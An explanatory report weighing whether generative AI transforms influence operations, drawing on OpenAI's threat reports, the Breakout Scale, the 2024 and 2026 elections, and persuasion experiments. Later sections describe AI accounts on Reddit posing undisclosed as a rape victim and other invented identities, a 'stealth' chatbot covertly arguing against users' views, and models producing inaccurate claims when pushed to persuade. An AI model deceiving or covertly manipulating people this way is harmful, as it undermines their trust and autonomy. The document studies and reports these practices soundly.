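# Does generative AI transform influence operations? OpenAI's findings and the debate over them

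## What OpenAI found, and how it measures impact

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or why. Governments run them, and so do marketing firms for paying clients. Their operators open fake social media accounts, invent journalists and experts, and build websites that pass for independent news outlets. Influence operations existed before generative AI, which produces text, images or audio on request. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, tried to influence the 2016 US election with paid staff who wrote their own posts.

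Generative AI looked likely to change that trade because it can produce fluent text in almost any language at almost no cost. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has reported since May 2024 on operators who used its models. It has mostly concluded that AI makes them more efficient but does not by itself win them an audience. The strength of that conclusion depends on what OpenAI can see and what it counts as impact.

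### What the investigators can see

In 2020, Ben Nimmo devised the scale that OpenAI now uses to rate impact. TIME identifies him as principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. His role there helps consistency, but it also means that the scores come from the company whose product is in question.

OpenAI's investigators start with ChatGPT accounts, where they can read what a user typed and what the model returned. They then search the public web for posts that match the generated text. Operators make this easier by also using ChatGPT for office work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a likely Chinese operation, nicknamed Sneer Review, whose staff had drafted a performance review with ChatGPT. The review listed timelines, target platforms and routine account upkeep, and it closely matched what investigators found on social media.

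OpenAI has incomplete information about activity outside its own product, so it does not always know how generated text reaches the internet and cannot tell for certain whether likes and views came from real people. In the Sneer Review operation, for example, investigators counted 220 comments written with ChatGPT for one TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist, while TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video. The operation probably wrote most of the visible comments itself.

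OpenAI can't see work done with other companies' models unless an operator mentions it. The company's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a case in which one did. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user returned and asked for help with the wording of a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of it only because of this second request. It is unknown how many other operators never came back after a refusal. The reports cover only the operators OpenAI caught, and careless operators are presumably easier to catch.

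### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper that the Brookings Institution published in 2020, sorted influence operations into six categories:

1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several social media platforms.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream news media amplify it.
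5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The important threshold is breakout, the point at which real communities, news media or public figures outside the operation take up its content. Nimmo wanted a measure that researchers could apply in real time, using evidence that others can check: where a post appeared and who repeated it. The attraction, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), is that analysts need not measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. The scale records how far content travelled, so a Category 4 rating does not show that readers believed it.

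The scale also doesn't measure audience size. In February 2026 OpenAI put a content farm tied to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category 3. The same report put No Bell, a likely Russian operation whose largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, higher, at the low end of Category 4. No Bell had placed articles on African news websites and, as far as OpenAI could see, the Rybar operation had not. The ordering is correct by Nimmo's definitions, but the Rybar operation's material could easily have reached more people than No Bell's.

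*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but has limits elsewhere. Some operations do not need a large audience. The Chinese user in the Takaichi case also described the harassment of individual dissidents. By that user's account, operators spread a fake obituary of a man who was alive, and on another occasion posed as US immigration officials to warn a critic. Such a warning could work even if only the critic saw it. OpenAI did not rate those activities.

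OpenAI's wording has also changed a little. Nimmo defines Category 2 by communities and platforms, whereas OpenAI usually describes it as activity on several platforms with no sign that real people picked up the content. OpenAI also uses judgment to place operations at the "low end" or "top end" of a category, so a difference of half a category between two operations probably means little.

### The conclusion of May 2024

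OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations that the company had disrupted in three months. Two came from Russia. One, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar, posted short political comments on Telegram and used ChatGPT to debug the code of the bot that posted them. The other, Doppelganger, is known for imitating the websites of real news organisations, according to an NPR story published by Michigan Public (2024). The other three operations were Spamouflage, a sprawling Chinese network; the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation; and Zero Zeno, OpenAI's name for the activity of the Israeli company STOIC.

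None of the five operations rated above Category 2. OpenAI said they did not appear to have "meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" because of its services. This is a claim about what AI added as well as how the operations performed.

AI helped the operators produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone. It also saved them time on tasks such as summarising social media posts and fixing code. Some networks wrote replies to their own posts to make it look as if people were interested. All five mixed AI output with older material, including handwritten posts and memes copied from elsewhere. Some operators mistakenly published the model's refusal messages on their own websites and accounts. Nimmo's summary, quoted by TIME, was "evolution, not revolution".

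OpenAI's explanation is that better and cheaper text did not bring readers because operators struggled with distribution, meaning the accounts with followers, news outlets, advertisements and recommendation feeds through which content reaches people. Nimmo told NPR that May that distribution was their main challenge. An operation needs both material and channels, and AI makes the material cheaper. If the operation already had more material than its channels could carry, making more of it at lower cost changes very little. In October 2024 Nimmo was still telling reporters that experiments with AI had not led to "meaningful breakthroughs" in building audiences, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024).

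Later cases fit this pattern. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The operators made this count themselves and had no obvious motive to understate it. High Five, an operation that OpenAI connected to a marketing company in the Philippines, set out to flood the comment sections of news outlets on Facebook. It wrote several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that received about 23,000 comments in total.

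The argument has a weakness, though, because writing and distribution are not fully separate. An editor who would have rejected a clumsy article may run a fluent one, and the news outlet then distributes it. If AI helps with anything beyond volume, this seems the most likely place, and it is where the higher ratings have come from.

### How the ratings have moved

OpenAI rated an operation above Category 2 as early as October 2024, when it put Stop News, a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company, in Category 3. It did so largely because of what OpenAI (2025) later called apparent "information partnerships". Ratings can also fall. By August 2025 the core X account of Stop News's Africa-focused brand had 172 followers, and Anvilogic, a security company, summarised OpenAI's October 2025 report as placing both of that report's influence operations in Category 2. Other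 operations never gained much of an audience. OpenAI found that the X account of one Iranian operation in early 2025 had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts.

The larger change came in 2026. Two operations in the February report reached the low end of Category 4, both by placing articles on news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covered a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) gave their ratings as 5 and 4, respectively. Between those two reports, OpenAI rated a likely Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs at the bottom of the scale, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a sham research institute that reached a low Category 3.

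The table follows the ratings from report to report. For the longer reports it is a selection.

| Report | Operation and apparent origin | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar and Doppelganger (Russia), Spamouflage (China), International Union of Virtual Media (Iran), Zero Zeno (Israel) | None above 2 | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | 3 | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Network around the X account al-Sarira (Iran) | Low 2 | OpenAI |
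| June 2025 | Sneer Review (China) | Low 3, if the engagement was real | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | High Five (Philippines) | 2 | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Stop News (Russia), Nine-emdash Line (China) | 2 | Anvilogic |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone (several countries), No Bell (Russia) | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | Top of 3 | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | 1 | OpenAI |
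| August 2026 | International Burke Institute campaign (Russia) | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | 5 | Johnson |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | 4 | Johnson |

The rise from 2 to 5 is weak evidence of a trend, because the cases are few and depend on which operations OpenAI happened to catch. The 5 and the 1 also came in the same year. The high and low ratings differ more clearly in method than in date, since the operations rated 4 or above got stories into news outlets. That method was not new in 2026. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) had already described a likely Chinese operation whose Spanish-language articles ran on Latin American news sites.

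A high rating also doesn't show how much AI contributed. Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The Category 5 rating therefore shows that an operation that uses AI can spread widely, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the spread.

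### Two cases: A2Z and Fish Food

Ratings leave out much detail, and two of OpenAI's cases show the relation between AI output and audience more directly. The first, described in OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), involved a cluster of accounts that used the company's API, which lets other software call a model, to write comments for X and Facebook. Many of the comments praised Azerbaijan or defended its human-rights record. The rest ranged so widely that OpenAI suspected a commercial operator with several clients.

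OpenAI identified about 150 social media accounts belonging to A2Z. It judged that running that many accounts in several languages would previously have required a large team. But the largest following that investigators found on X was 222. Even if all 150 accounts had been on X with 222 followers each and no overlap, they would have had only 33,300 followers in total.

After OpenAI banned the operators, the social media accounts stopped posting for weeks, which is a reason not to dismiss the case entirely. A team of human writers could have continued, so the silence suggests that A2Z depended on the model to operate at that size. The operators may also have stopped because they knew they had been discovered, or because a client withdrew. AI seems to have replaced paid writers here, but it did not bring the operation readers.

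Fish Food, the Rybar-linked content farm in the February 2026 report, comes closer to a test of the distribution argument. Its main user wrote batches of English-language comments with ChatGPT, and accounts with no declared link to Rybar then posted many of them on X and Telegram. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached those accounts. At least once, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

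The most viewed of the six tweets drew over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed drew 57 and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of a model to write the tweets.

The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. On the simple assumption that views rise in proportion to followers, follower count can account for most of the gap. But the large account also got between three and four times as many views per follower (about 0.25, compared with about 0.07 for the small one). Reposts, the platform's recommendations, the time of posting or the tweet's wording could each explain that difference. The follower figures also date from 26 January 2026, and the accounts may have been larger or smaller when they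 posted.

The comparison cannot show that AI authorship makes no difference, because the model wrote all six tweets. Testing whether the model helped or hurt would require human-written tweets posted from the same accounts under similar conditions, and OpenAI had none. The comparison does show that text from the same prompt can reach a large audience or practically nobody, and the account that posts it appears to make most of the difference.

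Rybar's own sales material supports the same conclusion. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of amplifiers. Among related plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Clients would largely be paying for distribution, which they would have little reason to do if a chatbot subscription could get them an audience.

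Reports from other companies can serve as a check on OpenAI's findings, but they are not fully independent of them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) grew out of indicators in a Meta threat report, and a lead from Meta also started the No Bell investigation. OpenAI's work on Spamouflage refers to earlier research by Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, and the June 2025 report recommends threat reports by Google and Anthropic for a fuller picture. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the actor behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had exposed that year. The companies therefore corroborate one another on who the operators are and how easily a banned operator can switch to a competitor's model, but this overlap does not provide a second measurement of the audience. Meta is better placed than OpenAI to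 measure it because Meta has records of who saw a post on Facebook or Instagram. Anthropic, like OpenAI, mostly sees the operator's side of the work.

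## The 2024 elections and the deepfakes that were feared

OpenAI starts from operators it has caught and then looks for their posts. The 2024 elections allowed a check on its findings by a different method, because fact-checkers, academics and social media companies spent the year looking for AI-made fakes that voters were seeing, whoever had made them. As many as two billion people could vote that year, and many commentators had predicted a flood of deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something.

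### The predictions and the incidents behind them

In 2023 one commentator warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" (quoted in Simon and Altay's 2025 review, *Don't Panic Yet*). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite that forecast as a fear that did not come true that year. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, according to Calvet-Bademunt.

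Two incidents made these fears concrete. The first came two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when a fake audio clip went viral that suggested the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud. The pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won, and some people called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay side with researchers who think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling explain both the clip's popularity and the result. They may well be right, but their explanation does not rule out a small effect, which polls had little time to detect.

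In January 2024, a robocall using a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. It reached up to 20,000 people. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. That covered only the recording, and someone still had to place the calls. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant who had hired him. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it only worked on someone who believed the president was phoning to ask them to stay at home.

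### OpenAI's election cases

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) covered four networks that produced at least some election content. OpenAI put all four in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale and saw none of them go viral or build a lasting audience.

Elections were a minor part of the work for two of the four. Zero Zeno, the Israeli operation, wrote comments about India's election for less than a day before OpenAI stopped it. A2Z added some comments about the European Parliament elections to its usual output. STORM-2035, an Iranian operation, put more work into the US race. It used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and comments for more than a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Most of the posts got few or no reactions. After Microsoft exposed the operation, one of its users asked ChatGPT for an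 article arguing that the exposure proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's.

The Rwandan network was the only one devoted entirely to an election, and its impact is the hardest to judge. It posted thousands of tweets in favour of the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front, and none that OpenAI found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But its hashtags sometimes appeared among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, was also promoting one of these hashtags, so OpenAI could not tell how much the fake accounts contributed. Engagement with individual posts is a poor measure of such a campaign because a trending hashtag can reach people who never react to the posts.

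The count of four networks is also incomplete for the year. The report came out before the US vote and does not cover Ghana's 2024 election. According to the University at Buffalo, investigators found 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to promote one party in that election.

A hoax about AI spread more widely than any other deceptive activity in the October report. On 18 June 2024 an X account posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of ChatGPT credits. It included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. But the code was invalid and misnamed the model, and OpenAI concluded that someone, probably in the United States, had written it by hand. The same account had earlier used OpenAI's model to start arguments about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat.

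In one screenshot the original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began asking questions. OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category 3, above every AI-assisted operation in the report. It suggested that people shared the post partly because they already believed Russian trolls to be laughably inept. The hoax complicates the distribution argument a little. Other people's accounts spread it, which fits that argument, but they did so because they liked the story, and the original poster didn't need a large following.

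### What the independent counts found

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections and sorted them by whether the maker meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 cases, which included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers, and campaigns that openly used AI, for instance to translate a speech. The other 39 included four financial scams. For each deceptive case, they estimated that making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

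This is good evidence that individual fakes did not depend on AI. It is weaker evidence about volume, because at a few hundred dollars each, a thousand fakes would be a serious expense. Still, the people making fakes in 2024 mostly did not use AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked falsehoods about the US election, found "cheap fakes" (media edited or taken out of context without AI) seven times as often as AI-generated content.

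*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. If so, creators could become more willing to deceive once those risks seemed smaller.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only cases that had gone viral. It confirmed 16 in the 2024 UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. For the UK election, the researchers relied on published reports of AI use. Sam Stockwell, who led the research, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025, in *Written evidence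 from The Alan Turing Institute*, that the institute's studies had found no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods meaningfully affected results anywhere in 2024. Stockwell added that these falsehoods were few compared with false claims by politicians and influencers, and that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all misinformation fact-checked on Meta's platforms during that year's major elections. The total appears to include misinformation on any subject, so AI's share of political misinformation could have been higher. Meta also had an interest in a reassuring number. In the month before the US vote, its image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and President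 Biden. Some of those users surely wanted a joke, but the figure suggests that refusals by AI companies kept some fakes out of circulation.

Simon and Altay gathered these findings with others. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of the content that professional fact-checkers examined. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, found AI in 1.35 per cent of its 1,695 checks. The results are impressively consistent, but the review draws on the other three counts and is not a fourth independent measurement. Kapoor, Narayanan and Simon had all argued in print before the elections that the danger was overstated. They deserve some credit for forecasting correctly, but their earlier position also means that sceptics made several of the judgments about what counted as deceptive or harmful.

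### From few deepfakes to little effect

Even if AI accounted for only a small share of election falsehoods, that would not show it had little effect on the elections. Most counts include only material that fact-checkers or reporters could find, so they miss much of what people send each other privately. OpenAI, for example, could see its model drafting what looked like direct messages on X for Bet Bot, a gambling spam network, but could not confirm that anyone had received them.

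Evidence from India supports the sceptics. Researchers there analysed two million WhatsApp messages, and of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. But a study of viral messages would miss a fake sent to a few thousand voters in one district. Stockwell thinks local contests carry more risk because fewer fact-checkers watch them and voters may be more open-minded about the candidates.

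Any list of known deepfakes also omits the ones that nobody recognised as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the WIRED database may be missing many entries, but say that other trackers had similar totals, such as the German Marshall Fund's list of 133, which began in September 2023. If both lists depended on news coverage, however, they would tend to miss the same fakes. Relying on news coverage could also exaggerate the problem, because reporters prefer striking cases and the ordinary AI fake probably reached fewer people than the ones that made the news.

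Nobody can rerun the 2024 elections without AI, so there is also no comparison from which to measure its effect. Simon and Altay argue that if deepfakes had swayed voters en masse, the effect would have shown up somewhere, for example as a gap between polls and results. This argument counts against the predictions of Armageddon, but it can't rule out a shift of one percentage point, which is smaller than many polling errors and large enough to decide a close race. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones. They are confident that the subtler effects were small too, mostly because older research found that political advertising barely moved voters.

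Counting deepfakes also leaves out the harm done when real people and events are mistaken for AI fakes. During the US campaign, people widely spread the claim that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fake because the side of her plane showed no reflection of the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the crowd was real and the plane was angled away from it. In Britain, people accused a parliamentary candidate of not existing because a profile picture looked AI-edited, and the candidate received online abuse. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage public figures gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated.

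Kapoor and Narayanan regard the liar's dividend as a real danger but leave it out of their analysis. Simon and Altay reply that politicians have always denied inconvenient evidence, and that partisans will accept a denial whatever the excuse. This seems fair about politicians but less convincing about ordinary confusion, which can arise without anyone lying. Stockwell found that some social media users could not tell whether the election material they saw was authentic.

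### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers worried about kinds of misuse that had less to do with changing people's minds. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) described financial scams built on deepfakes, attempts to reduce turnout, and false material planted where chatbots would pick it up. The fakes had also become more sophisticated and harder to debunk. In Ireland that October, a fake broadcast made to look like it came from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, announced that the presidential election had been cancelled, according to the blog of AI CERTs, a vendor. The blog is weak evidence for the details. A fake like this only has to be believed until the polls close, so evidence that voters rarely change their political views is little reassurance.

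AI content was no longer scarce in the US midterms of November 2026, at least in campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, reported in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that it had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with at least $19.7 million spent on them. By early September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending. The project found the ads through news coverage, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, and it calls both totals undercounts.

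In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. That implies campaigns spent roughly $62,000 or less on such ads in 2024, so the multiple reflects the small 2024 total as much as the large 2026 one.

Some of the ads were the deepfakes that people had feared two years earlier. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a realistic video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI, according to a study cited in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). This counts against the idea that fear for their reputations would keep political professionals honest. However, campaigns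 and allied groups bought most of the ads openly, so those ads were not influence operations.

The midterms provide evidence that OpenAI's cases do not, because these advertisers worked openly and paid for distribution, which covert operators usually lacked. Even so, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) found little sign that the ads helped the candidates they supported. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 per cent of the ads, and Republicans lost up and down the ballot. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas.

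These results count against any claim that AI attack ads are decisive. They do not show that the ads had no effect, because Democrats did well nationally and Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Measuring the ads' effect would require comparing people who saw them with similar people who did not.

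## What experiments on AI persuasion add

Researchers have made that kind of comparison in many experiments, choosing at random who reads a message or talks to a chatbot and then asking everyone the same question. The gap between the two groups' answers, usually in percentage points, is the persuasion effect. With AI it is often large. This finding and OpenAI's conclusion can both be right, because a very persuasive article may have almost no readers. OpenAI mostly measures how many people a message reaches, while an experiment measures how the message affects people who have agreed to read it.

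### Propaganda articles

An early test used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style, and had it write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and, for comparison, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything.

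Of the people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the article's main claim. Agreement was 19.1 points higher, at 43.5 per cent, among those who read a GPT-3 article, and 23.0 points higher, at 47.4 per cent, among those who read the real propaganda. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim, and once the researchers dropped them, the gap between AI and human text was no longer statistically significant. With better prompts and the best of three articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7 per cent. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, and an operator without such a survey would have to guess.

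The choice of claims probably helped make these effects so large. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Most Americans probably had no settled view on this, and agreeing with a claim right after reading an article that asserts it is very different from changing one's vote. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but the comparison with real propaganda is still relevant, because even in 2021 a model could write text nearly as persuasive as what covert propagandists had used.

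DCWeekly let researchers study the same question in a real operation. The site was linked to Russia and posed as a US news outlet with invented journalists until the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which is separate from the study of content creators with the same main title, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts. Before 20 September 2023, the site mostly copied stories from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced their names with its own. From that date, it used OpenAI's technology to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left some of the model's notes in the published articles. One credited GPT-3, and others mentioned a cynical tone towards the US government or a slant in favour of Republicans.

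The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, its daily output was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the pre-AI period. They used the busier part because the site had slowed in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the change. They could not rule out that something else, such as new staff or money, changed at the same time.

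The evidence on range of topics is more mixed. A statistical model estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers then calculated the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. H is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the shares become more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. H measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site that ran 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics. Rewriting let the operators use mainstream stories that originally lacked the slant they wanted. The site also ran more about guns and crime after the switch, even after the researchers adjusted for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

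Wack and colleagues showed 880 US adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using AI and ten published after. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. A survey of this size could miss a modest difference. Still, the site's output more than doubled when it began using AI, though AI may not have been the cause, with no obvious loss of persuasiveness.

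The study counted articles, not readers, so it can't show whether people read the extra output. DCWeekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated it, which would meet Nimmo's test for Category 5. The operators had created that story specially, and Wack and colleagues think the mass of reworked news served mainly as a backdrop that made the site look genuine. AI could have helped the special stories indirectly by supplying that backdrop, although readers found the copied articles just as credible.

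### Conversations with chatbots

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues; *Science* published the results that December. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points.

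Those gaps imply that the written messages shifted agreement by roughly seven points each, well below the 19 points for GPT-3's propaganda. The two studies scored agreement differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a smaller effect on issues such as tax and immigration, where people already have opinions.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. The researchers tried eight instructions, and the most persuasive was to supply information and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The emphasis on information also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the information instruction and 78 per cent under the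 others.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more facts starts to run out of true ones.

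The researchers took a small open model that can run on a laptop and had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator whom OpenAI has banned could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) turned from issues to candidates. Before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, also shifted opinion. Participants knew that the AI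 would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. It also quotes a commentary warning that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when instructed to be truthful.

Part of the effect lasts. About a third of it remained after more than a month in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and 36 to 42 per cent remained after one month in the Science study. Less remained in the longest follow-up so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Five to ten months after a conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

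In the conversations themselves, the AI had beaten elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say in a few minutes, so it doesn't help an operator whose target reads one sentence and scrolls past.

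### Persuasion without disclosure

Unlike the participants in those experiments, the people tested on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, had not signed up for research. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers replied to these users from AI-powered accounts without disclosing the use of AI. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

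The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that replies tailored to the poster's apparent age, politics and other traits earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for untailored replies. Replies from a model trained on the forum's past winning comments earned one 9 per cent of the time, and human comments did so 3 per cent of the time.

The human rate isn't a fair control, because the researchers assigned posts at random among their three AI methods but had no matching group of human writers, and the 3 per cent covers direct replies of every quality. They also excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).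 Users may have awarded some of the deltas more because of these invented identities than because of the arguments.

The forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the accounts impersonated people and that the test broke a rule against AI comments. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked whether users could still trust that they were talking to people. The Zurich team replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. Reddit prepared legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the team had decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*),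 and no published version has appeared since.

A later experiment with consenting participants and a proper control group had a very different result. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved support for the policy by one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

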